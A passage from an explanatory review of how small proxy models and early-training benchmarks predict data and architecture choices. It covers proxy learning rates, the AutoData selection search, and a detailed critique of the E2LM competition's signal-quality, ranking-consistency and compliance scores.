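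This suggested the simple remedy of training the proxy models with a learning rate far below normal. To test it, Wang and colleagues assembled 23 data recipes: ten mixtures from the Pile (a collection of text from many sources), three established web corpora, six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text, and four versions of DCLM-Baseline with stricter filters. They ranked the recipes with three small proxies, GPT2-Small, OPT-125M and Pythia-70M.

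Their target models were GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-1B. For every recipe, they tuned the target over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes (the amount of text per training step) and three strengths of weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero). They argue that this is the right comparison because a team training a large model will tune its settings to its chosen corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

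At standard learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.001, the Spearman correlation between the proxy ranking and the ranking of the tuned GPT2-Large models was below 0.75 for all three proxies. It rose above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies below 78% and above 88%. Wang and colleagues recommend rates between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The rankings also varied less between seeds at these rates and settled sooner. With Pythia-70M, the correlation passed 0.95 after 27% of the training steps.

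They also measured how much a wrong choice raises the large model's loss, which decision accuracy does not show. If a developer takes the proxy's top few recipes, tunes a large model on each and keeps the best, the loss may still be higher than with the best recipe overall. With standard learning rates and only a few recipes, the increase could exceed 0.25 in validation loss, comparable to the gap between the best and worst of the six web-text mixtures.

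Some direct evidence also supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues summed the term a over the first 2,000 steps of GPT2-Small runs. The sum's correlation with the final loss of the tuned large models stayed around 0.88 even at higher learning rates, where the correlation for the small models' own loss fell below 0.4.

The main results rank recipes by their loss on the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes consist of text from the Pile. Wang and colleagues explain that at a tiny learning rate, the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. This could make the Pile recipes easy to separate from the rest and so inflate the correlation. The method also improved the rankings on most individual benchmarks, but a model trained this way learns slowly, so many of its benchmark scores are probably close to chance. The approach is safest when the validation text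 represents what the developer wants the model to learn.

In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula for each model size and used it for all 25 corpora, so their 80% shows how well small runs predict large runs that were not tuned to each corpus. Wang and colleagues object that such conclusions may depend on the settings used. Nobody has retuned the DataDecide models to see how much the 80% would change.

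### When a program picks the winners

The risk of choosing a data recipe that scored well by luck grows with the number of candidates, which matters now that AI agents can generate and test recipes by themselves. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let three language models write programs that select training documents. Each program picks 14.4 million of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a web corpus. The system trains a proxy model with 125 million parameters on a sample of the selection, and the language model uses the proxy's score to write the next program. The searches produced 1,200 programs. Some aimed for low bits per byte on held-out ClimbMix text, and others for a high CORE score, the 22-task average from DataComp-LM.

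To reduce seed noise, Meng and colleagues trained four proxy models on each program's sample of 880,000 documents, using a different seed for each model. Averaging the four runs halves the standard deviation due to the seed. It doesn't remove the variation due to which documents were sampled, because all four runs use the same ones.

Picking the best score from many programs overstates the winner's quality on average. Among 200 equally good programs with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will average about 2.7 standard deviations better than the true value. Averaging four runs per program reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Training new models with the winning program and ignoring the score that won the search guards against it.

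Meng and colleagues did this at five model sizes with three seeds each. They compared the two winning programs with a random sample of ClimbMix and three existing selection methods. The table gives bits per byte at three of the sizes, where lower is better:

| Selection method | 125 million parameters | 897 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoData, chosen for bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
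| Random sample | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| AutoData, chosen for CORE | 0.9529 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
| RegMix (adjusts the mix of topics) | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Perplexity filter (keeps text of medium difficulty) | 0.9605 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
| DCLM classifier (keeps text it rates highly) | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

Between 125 million and 897 million parameters, 12 of the 15 pairs of methods keep their order, a decision accuracy of 80%. But the other three pairs are those among the top three methods, whose order is completely reversed. A developer would have to choose between these three, since the existing methods were far enough behind that even a crude test would have ruled them out.

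Part of this reversal is not meaningful, because at 897 million parameters the gap between the random sample and the program chosen for bits per byte is smaller than the variation between seeds. The change is much clearer for the program chosen for CORE, which was well behind the random sample at the size used for the search and ahead of it at 897 million parameters.

Meng and colleagues report that AutoData significantly beat the alternatives on bits per byte at every size up to 897 million parameters. This holds for the better of its two programs at each size, but neither led at every size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the random sample was about level with both. On CORE, the program chosen for that score averaged 0.273 at that size, compared with 0.261 for the random sample, but with only three seeds the difference was not statistically significant.

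## How did the E2LM competition score benchmarks for early training?

In 2025, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi ran the E2LM competition (Early Training Evaluation of Language Models) as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants had to design a test of scientific knowledge that works on small models early in training. TII gave each benchmark a single score that combined the benchmark's monotonicity, smoothness and ranking consistency with a check for scientific content, and offered prizes for the highest scores.

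### The models and the rules

The organisers, Yagoubi and colleagues, trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each size had a deep version with 32 layers and a wide version with 16 broader layers. Every model trained on a trillion tokens. The organisers used two training mixtures, one of random web pages from FineWeb and one richer in knowledge. The richer mixture was 50% educational web text, 21.6% code, 18.9% mathematical web text and 9.5% text from a collection called TxT360.

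Entrants could download checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens of training. The organisers withheld the later checkpoints and a model trained only on web pages. According to the E2LM Competition's *Evaluation Metric*, this was to prevent entries tailored to the released checkpoints. The protection was only partial, because each upload returned a total score that also drew on the hidden checkpoints, and the E2LM Competition's *Competition Rules* allowed ten entries a day. The hidden checkpoints were also later stages of the same training runs, so a test that happened to suit those runs could do well on both sets.

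An entry consisted of 100 to 15,000 questions with answers, plus code for the metric. The upper limit was high enough to include the whole MMLU test set, and the lower limit let small teams take part. The largest model needed about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so entrants could do all their work on free cloud services.

The E2LM competition opened on 14 July 2025, and its organisers were to announce the results on 10 November, according to its paper, *From Noise to Knowledge*. TII counted 156 participants and 128 registered teams. Of 236 submissions, 136 passed and 100 failed, and the passing ones came from only 12 teams.

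The total score has three parts:

total = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

Scientific compliance is based on the gap in scores between a model trained on the knowledge-rich mixture and one trained only on web pages.

### Signal quality

Signal quality measures how steadily and smoothly scores rise over the public checkpoints. It is the average of monotonicity and autocorrelation. Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation that FineTasks uses, with negative values replaced by zero.

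Autocorrelation compares the curve with a copy of itself shifted by ℓ checkpoints. If x(i) is the score at checkpoint i and x̄ is the mean of all n scores, the published formula is:

ρ(ℓ) = Σ(x(i) − x̄)(x(i+ℓ) − x̄) / √(Σ(x(i) − x̄)² × Σ(x(i+ℓ) − x̄)²)

The sums run from i = 1 to i = n − ℓ. The autocorrelation score is the average absolute value of ρ(ℓ) over shifts ℓ from one checkpoint to a quarter of the number of checkpoints.

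For example, five checkpoints that score 27%, 29%, 28%, 31% and 33% have a monotonicity of 0.9. With five checkpoints the only shift is 1, so the formula compares each score with the next. The result is 0.36, and signal quality is (0.9 + 0.36)/2 = 0.63.

But Yagoubi and colleagues call ρ a Pearson correlation, and an ordinary Pearson correlation of the same four pairs is 0.64, which would raise signal quality to 0.77. The values differ because an ordinary Pearson correlation measures the earlier scores from their own mean (28.75) and the later scores from theirs (30.25), while the published formula measures both from the overall mean of 29.6. With the published formula, part of the rise in a rising curve therefore counts as disagreement.

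For a straight rising line over 20 checkpoints, the published formula gives 0.98, 0.93, 0.83, 0.68 and 0.50 for shifts of one to five, an average of 0.78. An ordinary Pearson correlation gives 1 for every shift. Adding checkpoints would not bring the formula's average up to 1, because it never gets much above 0.84 for a straight line.

The scores that the organisers report are higher than that. For MMLU-var, which is MMLU in the cloze format, autocorrelation ranges from 0.93 to 0.99. HellaSwag has a signal quality of 0.992, which requires an autocorrelation of at least 0.984 even if its monotonicity is perfect. Entrants calculated signal quality with a notebook from the E2LM Competition's *Starter kit*, and these values suggest that its code uses the ordinary Pearson correlation. The table applies that version to some invented curves:

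| Curve over 20 checkpoints | Monotonicity | Autocorrelation | Signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight fall | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Regular swing between a lower and a higher score | 0.09 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Independent noise around a flat line (average) | about 0.09 | about 0.20 | about 0.14 |

A benchmark on which models get steadily worse still gets half the marks, because a curve and its mirror image have the same autocorrelation. When the organisers scored 24 existing benchmarks, 13 of them, including MMLU, got less than half the marks.

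The absolute values cause a different problem. The swinging curve has a correlation of −1 with a copy of itself shifted by one checkpoint, and +1 with a copy shifted by two. These would largely cancel out if the formula didn't take absolute values, but because it does, a curve that jumps up and down at every checkpoint counts as perfectly smooth. Real scores seldom alternate so regularly, but replacing negative correlations with zero, as the formula already does for monotonicity, would have been safer.

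The last row shows that signal quality doesn't fall to zero when a benchmark contains no signal. Random noise has some correlation with time and with its own past by chance, and the formula includes that correlation. The average of 0.14 is for 20 checkpoints and would be lower with more.

### Ranking consistency

To measure ranking consistency, the organisers compared the deep and the wide model at each size. They averaged each model's scores over the checkpoints between 100 and 200 billion tokens and noted which was ahead. They then looked at the checkpoints from 220 billion to one trillion tokens:

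consistency at one size = later checkpoints with the same leader / all later checkpoints

Ranking consistency is the average over the three sizes. Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as Kendall's τ, but they award 1 or 0, whereas τ for two models is either 1 or −1. Ranking consistency is therefore a decision accuracy for one pair of models, with chance at 0.5. MMLU-var's score of 0.837 corresponds to an average τ of 0.67, which is the figure to compare with results from FineWeb2 or the Oslo study.

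These are the figures behind the MMLU-var baseline. The organisers calculated signal quality from the deep model of each size:

| Model size | Monotonicity | Autocorrelation | Signal quality | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.511 |
| 3 billion | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 1.0 |
| Average | | | 0.959 | 0.837 |

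At 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the model that was ahead early stayed ahead at every later checkpoint. At one billion, the early leader was ahead at only about half of them (the score of 0.5106 matches 24 out of 47). The two models may have been equally good and kept changing places, or the other model may have overtaken the early leader halfway through and stayed ahead. The score would be the same in both cases, but the early ranking would be misleading only in the second.

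Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is bad, either. The organisers used two architectures only to have different models of the same size, not to test whether depth is better than width. Nobody knows which model is better, and if they are equally good, even an excellent benchmark will score about 0.5.

A bad benchmark can also score well on ranking consistency. Suppose one model at each size gains a lasting lead by chance after 220 billion tokens, regardless of which model led before. Each size then scores either 0 or 1, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all three score 1. MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, has a signal quality of 0.116, which is what noise would produce. Yet its ranking consistency is 0.713, higher than PIQA's 0.690, even though scores on PIQA rise clearly.

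Six models form 15 pairs, but ranking consistency uses only three of those pairs. The other 12 each match a larger model with a smaller one, and the larger model should usually score higher. In the organisers' plots, MMLU-var scores follow model size, while multiple-choice MMLU scores show no clear order until about 180 billion tokens, when the wide 3-billion-parameter model starts to score higher than the others. Including the 12 pairs would have allowed each benchmark's ranking to be checked against one that is probably correct, though these pairs are easier to rank than the options developers usually choose between.

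TII concludes that rankings on MMLU-var and ARC-Easy at 200 billion tokens remained largely consistent up to a trillion, though not for every configuration, and that this may not hold for models above 3 billion parameters. The result is encouraging but rests on three pairs of models. On MMLU-var, two of the three pairs kept their order throughout. If early and late leads were unrelated, two given pairs would both keep their order by chance one time in four.

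### Scores of existing benchmarks

For MMLU-var, the total is:

0.5 × 0.959 + 0.1 × 0.837 + 0.4 × 0.384 = 0.4795 + 0.0837 + 0.1536 = 0.717

Yagoubi and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks in the same way:

| Benchmark | Total | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.717 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.655 | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.394 |
| SciQ | 0.627 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.316 |
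| HellaSwag | 0.590 | 0.992 | 0.936 | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.915 | 0.369 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.522 | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.000 |
| PIQA | 0.495 | 0.842 | 0.690 | 0.013 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.463 | 0.532 | 0.562 | 0.353 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.426 | 0.677 | 0.877 | 0.000 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 0.398 | 0.477 | 0.573 | 0.256 |
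| MATH | 0.398 | 0.266 | 0.672 | 0.494 |
| WinoGrande | 0.363 | 0.590 | 0.588 | 0.022 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.360 | 0.285 | 0.574 | 0.400 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.357 | 0.352 | 0.675 | 0.283 |
| DROP | 0.349 | 0.573 | 0.386 | 0.059 |
| BoolQ | 0.316 | 0.327 | 0.771 | 0.188 |
| ANLI, round 2 (whether one text follows from another) | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.433 | 0.241 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 0.243 | 0.342 | 0.716 | 0.000 |
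| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.402 | 0.049 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.154 | 0.224 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| TruthfulQA, second scoring method | 0.152 | 0.180 | 0.625 | 0.000 |
| TruthfulQA, first scoring method | 0.149 | 0.226 | 0.355 | 0.000 |
| MuSR | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.713 | 0.000 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze format about doubles its total score, from 0.360 to 0.717. Signal quality accounts for 0.337 of the 0.357 gain. Compliance is slightly lower in the cloze format.

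The totals at the bottom of the table are about what a benchmark of pure noise could score. Such a benchmark would total 0.12 if it had a signal quality of 0.14, a ranking consistency of 0.5 and no compliance. ANLI round 1 is below this figure and MuSR is just above it. A benchmark can also have a low total even if it tests the right subject. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are both demanding tests of academic knowledge, and the organisers explain that benchmarks like MATH and MMLU-Pro rank low mainly because their scores are too noisy this early in training.

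GSM8K comes fifth, although Madaan and colleagues' larger models solved very few of its problems after about as much training. The mathematical text in the knowledge-rich mixture may explain GSM8K's high rank. If so, a benchmark's score depends partly on what the test models were trained on, and a team training on ordinary web pages shouldn't expect the same curve.

These scores don't always agree with Heineman and colleagues' reanalysis of DataDecide. HellaSwag has a higher signal quality than ARC-Easy, but small models in DataDecide ranked corpora correctly more often on ARC-Easy. GSM8K has one of the highest ranking consistencies in the table, yet its decision accuracy in DataDecide was no better than guessing. The two projects used different models and data, and DataDecide compares training corpora, whereas ranking consistency compares architectures. Still, a developer choosing between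 corpora can't assume that a benchmark will identify the better one because it gives a smooth curve or a steady lead between two architectures.

### What the weights reward

Yagoubi and colleagues gave signal quality and compliance most of the weight in the total score because they considered these the most important criteria. The rules let them change the formula during the warm-up phase, but TII reports the same weights after the contest. To validate the formula, the organisers ranked existing benchmarks with it and found science tests such as ARC-Easy near the top. They did not test whether a higher-scoring benchmark leads to better decisions about training.

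How much each part affects the total score also depends on how much benchmarks differ on it. In the table, signal quality ranges from 0.116 to 0.992, which can change the total by 0.44. Differences in compliance can change it by 0.20, and differences in ranking consistency by only 0.06. Removing ranking consistency would leave the top eight benchmarks in the same order.

Ranking consistency is the part of the score closest to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the model that looks better now will still look better later. But it is computed from only three pairs of models, so a small weight is sensible. If one pair changes from complete agreement to complete disagreement, ranking consistency falls by a third. This lowers the total score by 0.033 at a weight of 0.1, and would lower it by 0.133 at a weight of 0.4.

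The next table recalculates the totals of the top six benchmarks with other weights, in the order signal quality, ranking consistency, compliance:

| Benchmark | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 (official) | Equal weights | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.717 | 0.727 | 0.853 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.655 | 0.683 | 0.784 |
| SciQ | 0.627 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
| HellaSwag | 0.590 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| GSM8K | 0.566 | 0.646 | 0.730 |
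| LAMBADA | 0.522 | 0.549 | 0.748 |

The same six benchmarks stay on top under each weighting, but their order changes. With equal weights, GSM8K, SciQ and HellaSwag are practically level. When ranking consistency and compliance swap weights, HellaSwag comes first. If the other two parts of the score keep their five-to-one ratio, HellaSwag overtakes MMLU-var once the weight of compliance drops below about 0.10. One passage of the organisers' proposal gives the weights as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, although the calculation beside it uses the official ones. Even that small change would put GSM8K ahead of HellaSwag.

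The overall score adds up its parts, so a high score on one can make up for a zero on another. HellaSwag scores 0.590 with zero compliance, well above multiple-choice MMLU. To deal with this, the organisers used a separate check to keep commonsense tests off the leaderboard. FineTasks instead set minimum values for individual properties, so a task with a very smooth curve could still fail.

Adding the component scores together also hides why a benchmark scored as it did. WinoGrande and multiple-choice MMLU have almost the same total, at 0.363 and 0.360, but WinoGrande gets most of its total from signal quality and almost nothing from compliance, while MMLU gets more from compliance than from signal quality. A developer who needs a score curve to track during training would choose WinoGrande, despite its slightly uneven rise, but would learn little from it about the model's knowledge of science.

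### What the winners improved

The MMLU-var baseline was hard to beat on two of the three parts of the score. Its signal quality was already 0.959, so improving it could add at most 0.02 to the total score. Improving ranking consistency could add at most 0.016, while a perfect compliance score would have added almost 0.25. Entrants who started from MMLU-var therefore had much more to gain from compliance, even though signal quality has the largest weight.

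*Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, one of the winning solutions, from team Morai, combined a continuous metric with a filter that kept half of the MMLU questions. TII reports that the metric alone scored 0.72 and that adding the filter raised the total to 0.801. Compliance rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Because compliance has a weight of 0.4 in the total, that rise accounts for 0.08 of the 0.081 improvement. The filter selected questions on which the competition's own models had made progress, so new models might show a smaller gain.

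*Do you Know your Dataset?* presents the winning solution from Team Shaikespear, which tried many existing datasets and focused on compliance because of how the organisers scored entries. The team's best score was 0.76, with a science benchmark called SciKnowEval. MMLU-Pro in the cloze format scored 0.754, compared with 0.731 for MMLU in the team's own tests. MMLU-Pro had lower signal quality and ranking consistency than MMLU, but its higher compliance (0.542 against 0.419) more than offset both.

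The team's figure for MMLU is higher than the official baseline of 0.717 only because compliance is higher, at 0.419 instead of 0.384. The team lists 15,858 questions, while the test set has 14,042. This might explain the difference, although signal quality and ranking consistency are identical to three decimals. SciKnowEval scores 0.03 or 0.04 higher than ordinary MMLU questions, depending on which MMLU figure is used.

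The winner of the best student solution award, *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation* by team Noor, also filtered MMLU-var and replaced accuracy with a continuous metric.

The published totals have no error bars. If the lead reversed at one model size, a total would change by up to 0.033. That is more than the gap between SciKnowEval and the team's own MMLU result, and not much less than Morai's 0.04 lead over SciKnowEval.

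## How can one check that an early score reflects scientific knowledge?

HellaSwag had the highest signal quality of the 24 existing benchmarks that the E2LM organisers scored, but it doesn't test science. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a woman is chasing a dog outside, trying to give it a bath. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model can improve steadily at such questions without learning any chemistry. A smooth curve and a stable ranking therefore show that a benchmark measures something consistently, but not that it measures scientific knowledge.

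HellaSwag may not be a clean test of common sense. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between the endings without seeing the scene. Llama 3.2 1B, a fully trained model with about a billion parameters, got 62% of the questions right with the scene and 47% without it. Guessing gets 25%, so 22 of the model's 37 points above chance did not depend on the scene. Chizhov and colleagues blame flaws in the endings. An early GPT model generated the wrong endings, and a newer language model used to check them flagged utterly implausible wording in 85.1% of the questions. Part of the rise in a HellaSwag curve may therefore come from a model getting better at telling natural text from clumsy text.

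### Comparing two training mixtures

For the E2LM competition, Yagoubi and colleagues checked what a benchmark measures by training models on different text. If a benchmark tests scientific knowledge, a model trained on science-rich text should score higher than an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web pages. They used the competition's two mixtures. One consists of random FineWeb pages, and the other, the knowledge-rich mixture, draws half its text from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages.

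The compliance score is the average gap between the two models:

compliance = max(0, Σ(sᵢ − wᵢ)/n)

Here sᵢ is the science-trained model's score at checkpoint i, wᵢ is the web-only model's score, and n is the number of checkpoints. If the science-trained model scores 30%, 33% and 35% at three checkpoints and the web-only model scores 28%, 29% and 31%, the gaps are 2, 4 and 4 points. The average is 3.3 points, so compliance is 0.033. If the web-only model scores higher on average, compliance is zero.

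The organisers' worked example uses two models with the same architecture and a billion parameters each, although another passage gives the web-only model's size as half a billion. If the sizes do match, neither size nor training length can explain the gap between them, because both models trained for equally long.

### A missing step in the formula

The printed formula can't have produced the published compliance scores. In TII's plots, accuracy on MMLU-var (MMLU in the cloze format) ranges from about 0.25 to 0.35, so even if the web-only model got every question wrong, the gap would be at most about 0.35. The published compliance for MMLU-var is 0.384. Yagoubi and colleagues call the score a normalised gap, but their formula contains no normalisation.

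The organisers needed to rescale scores somehow, because entrants could choose their own metric. Multiplying all of a benchmark's scores by ten would not change its signal quality or ranking consistency, but it would multiply the printed compliance score by ten.

One possibility is that the organisers divided the gap by the range of scores that the two models covered. Two invented benchmarks show what this would do:

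| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Average gap | Gap ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | 24% and 26% | 0.8 points | 0.40 |
| Clearly rising | 25% and 35% | 3.8 points | 0.38 |

This is a guess, but it would explain why multiple-choice MMLU has a compliance of 0.400, slightly more than MMLU-var, even though most of the competition's models scored near chance on the multiple-choice version.

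A small gap between two models that score near chance may not reflect a difference in knowledge. Suppose one model always answers B, which is correct for 25.5% of the questions, and the other always answers C, which is correct for 24.7%. The first model will be 0.8 points ahead at every checkpoint, although neither uses any knowledge of the subject.

### What else the gap could reflect

The two mixtures differ in more than their scientific content. Code and mathematical pages make up 40.5% of the knowledge-rich mixture. Training on mathematics probably helps explain why MATH has the highest compliance of the 24 benchmarks, at 0.494. Code could widen the gap on multiple-choice tests if, as Robinson and colleagues suspected, it helps models match option letters to answers. Educational pages may also contain more quizzes than ordinary web pages, which would make the question format more familiar.

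The organisers' loss curves fit this concern. On text from FineWeb-Edu, the two models' losses were close, and early in training they were hard to tell apart. This is not surprising, since FineWeb-Edu is a selection of FineWeb pages and the web-only model would have seen similar text. The gap was much larger on every other dataset in the comparison, and it often exceeded the whole fall in loss during training. So the models may differ more in their exposure to other kinds of text than in what they learned from educational prose.

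Some compliance scores are hard to explain by the benchmark's subject. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, has a compliance of 0.353, close to the 0.316 for SciQ, which asks science exam questions. GPQA also asks science questions, at graduate level, but its compliance is only 0.049. The three rounds of ANLI all test whether one text follows from another, but compliance is 0.241 for the second and zero for the other two.

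Chance probably accounts for some of this. The organisers describe only one pair of models, and the formula replaces negative averages with zero, so a benchmark that measured nothing would still get a positive score about half the time. Averaging over checkpoints doesn't fix this if one run happens to have a lasting advantage.

Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the low totals of MATH and MMLU-Pro to noise. That noise could explain why MMLU-Pro has a compliance of zero, but not why MATH has the highest compliance. Across all 24 benchmarks, signal quality and compliance correlate at only about 0.15.

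Compliance also depends on how evaluators ask and score the questions. MMLU-Pro's compliance was zero in the organisers' tests but 0.542 in Team Shaikespear's cloze version. When the team replaced accuracy with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, compliance fell to 0.37, according to TII. The questions cover the same subjects in each case, so low compliance is not good evidence that a benchmark lacks scientific content.

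### Checking the questions themselves

The organisers also checked each entry's content directly. They gave the questions to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with instructions to accept those that need scientific, academic or professional knowledge. It was to reject those that need only common sense, general language skills or trivia. An entry passed automatically if GPT-4o accepted more than 80% of its questions, and experts reviewed the rest by hand. The organisers tried the prompt on existing benchmarks:

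| Benchmark | Questions accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 100 |
| ARC-Easy | 93 |
| SciQ | 87 |
| MuSR | 34 |
| TruthfulQA | 27 |
| HellaSwag | 10 |
| WinoGrande | 7 |

The check separates academic tests from commonsense tests well, but it defines science very broadly, accepting subjects such as law, marketing, theology, art history and literary theory. MMLU's perfect score therefore shows only that its questions are academic. The organisers also used these benchmarks to calibrate the prompt, so the results aren't an independent test of it. The threshold is loose too, since an entry of 15,000 questions could include almost 3,000 about everyday common sense without triggering a review.

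Team Noor applied a stricter rule when it filtered MMLU-var. It automatically kept questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. For fields such as biology and medicine, it asked a language model to judge each question five times and kept the question only if all five verdicts were positive.

A model can answer some science questions without scientific knowledge. SciQ prompts, for example, include a supporting passage. In one prompt, the question is what compounds capable of accepting electrons are called, and the passage includes the statement that compounds capable of accepting electrons are called oxidants. A model can answer by copying "oxidants" from the passage.

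To catch such cases, the organisers searched each prompt for the text of the correct answer. They found it in 82% of SciQ questions, which may be why small models produce such a clear curve on this benchmark. They planned to exclude these questions from all entries. An exact search misses passages that give the answer in other words, and it flags questions that mention all the options but still require the model to know which is right. It also doesn't apply to multiple-choice prompts, where the options are always present and the answer is a letter.

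### SciScore and the STEM subsets

Team Shaikespear tried to measure how scientific each individual question is. Its SciScore compares the probability that two models give to the correct answer a after the question q:

SciScore = (1/|a|) × log(p_s(a | q)/p_g(a | q))

Here p_s is the probability from a scientific model, p_g is the probability from a general one, and |a| is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose the general model gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.08 and the scientific model gives it 0.32. If the answer has two tokens, the SciScore is log(4)/2 = 0.69, using natural logarithms. The score would be the same if both probabilities were ten times smaller, so SciScore does not favour easy questions over hard ones.

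The result depends on the choice of models. The team used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B as the general model and LogiLlama as the scientific one, and it describes LogiLlama as the same model with further training on scientific reasoning data. But Goppa AI's *LogiLlama* model card emphasises logical reasoning and mentions domain-specific knowledge without naming a science. A high SciScore may therefore identify a question that calls for reasoning, or an answer written in a style LogiLlama learned.

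SciScore also ignores the wrong answers. If LogiLlama also gave "oxygen" four times the probability, the SciScore for the photosynthesis question would still be 0.69, although the model would be no better at telling the two gases apart. Subtracting the average SciScore of the wrong options would correct for this.

The team used SciScore to pick 15,000 questions from a pool of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and its own collection of university exam questions. The selection had a compliance of 0.47, between MMLU's 0.42 and MMLU-Pro's 0.54. A random selection from the pool might have done about as well, but the team doesn't report one. *Do you Know your Dataset?* describes the filtering strategies as preliminary.

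A simpler experiment tells us more about compliance. The team divided MMLU and MMLU-Pro into STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the rest, and scored each part in the cloze format:

| Questions | Compliance | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, STEM | 0.452 | 0.718 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 0.401 | 0.722 |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.574 | 0.749 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.447 | 0.680 |

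STEM questions have higher compliance in both benchmarks, as they should. But the other subjects in MMLU still get 89% of the STEM score, and their total is slightly higher because their curves are smoother. The knowledge-rich mixture seems to help with academic questions in general, and only a little more with scientific ones. The difference of 0.051 in MMLU is also fairly small given the uncertainty in these scores, since the organisers' and the team's compliance figures for the whole of MMLU in the cloze format differ by 0.035.

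The team's other datasets suggest that compliance depends as much on the mixture as on the subject. Computer science and telecommunications questions both had a compliance of 0.48, compared with 0.35 for OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. The large share of code in the mixture could explain part of this gap, although the datasets also differ in difficulty and style. The university exam questions had a compliance of only 0.19, although they are clearly scientific. The team attributes this to missing context or undefined symbols in many of the questions.

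### What better evidence would look like

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Such evidence should show that the questions cover the whole subject, and that the scores agree with other tests of the same ability and agree less with tests of different abilities.

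The two-mixture experiment could provide much stronger evidence if it changed one ingredient at a time. Suppose that researchers replace a tenth of an ordinary web mixture with other text and get these invented scores:

| Replacement text | Biology test (%) | Law test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 31 |
| Biology | 35 | 31 |
| Law | 30 | 36 |
| Code | 30 | 31 |

This pattern would be good evidence that the biology test measures knowledge of biology. If code also raised the biology score by five points, the test would probably be measuring something else as well. Each mixture would need several seeds, which would take a lot of compute, but the models could be small.

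Comparing a new benchmark with established science tests takes fewer resources, but the choice of models matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied methods for explaining many benchmark scores with a few underlying abilities. When these methods ignore model size, the main "ability" they find often mostly reflects size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns's alternative accounts for both size and measurement error, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

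Training length causes the same problem for early checkpoints. Scores on HellaSwag and MMLU-var both rise during training, so they will correlate strongly across the checkpoints of a single run. But the competition's two mixtures produced similar scores on one benchmark and different scores on the other. A fairer test would compare models of the same size and training length that were trained on different data, such as the DataDecide models. If two benchmarks both measure scientific knowledge, the models that score unusually well on one should also score unusually well on the other, but not necessarily on HellaSwag.

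Developers can also adapt the test that Chizhov and colleagues applied to HellaSwag, by removing the question from a cloze prompt and measuring how often a checkpoint still prefers the correct answer. If accuracy without the question rises almost as fast as accuracy with it, most of the improvement comes from the wording of the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately, so that trouble with the format isn't mistaken for missing knowledge.

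They also recommend checking whether the questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. This matters particularly for the compliance score. If the educational pages include published exam questions that the web-only model never saw, the science-trained model could score higher by remembering the answers, which would raise compliance.

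## Which prompt and metric give the clearest signal?

How developers ask a benchmark's questions and how they turn the model's probabilities into a score can both change which model looks better. The two metrics with the strongest published results, answer probability and bits per byte, are calculated from the correct answer alone. They usually give a steadier signal than accuracy early in training, but they can improve even when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

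### Six scores for one question

In the photosynthesis example, an early checkpoint gave the correct answer, carbon dioxide, a probability of 0.08. It gave oxygen 0.12, nitrogen 0.03 and helium 0.005. Suppose that a later checkpoint gives the four gases 0.12, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. In the table, p(c) is the probability of the correct answer, p(w) is the probability of a wrong one, and log is the natural logarithm:

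| Metric | Formula | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
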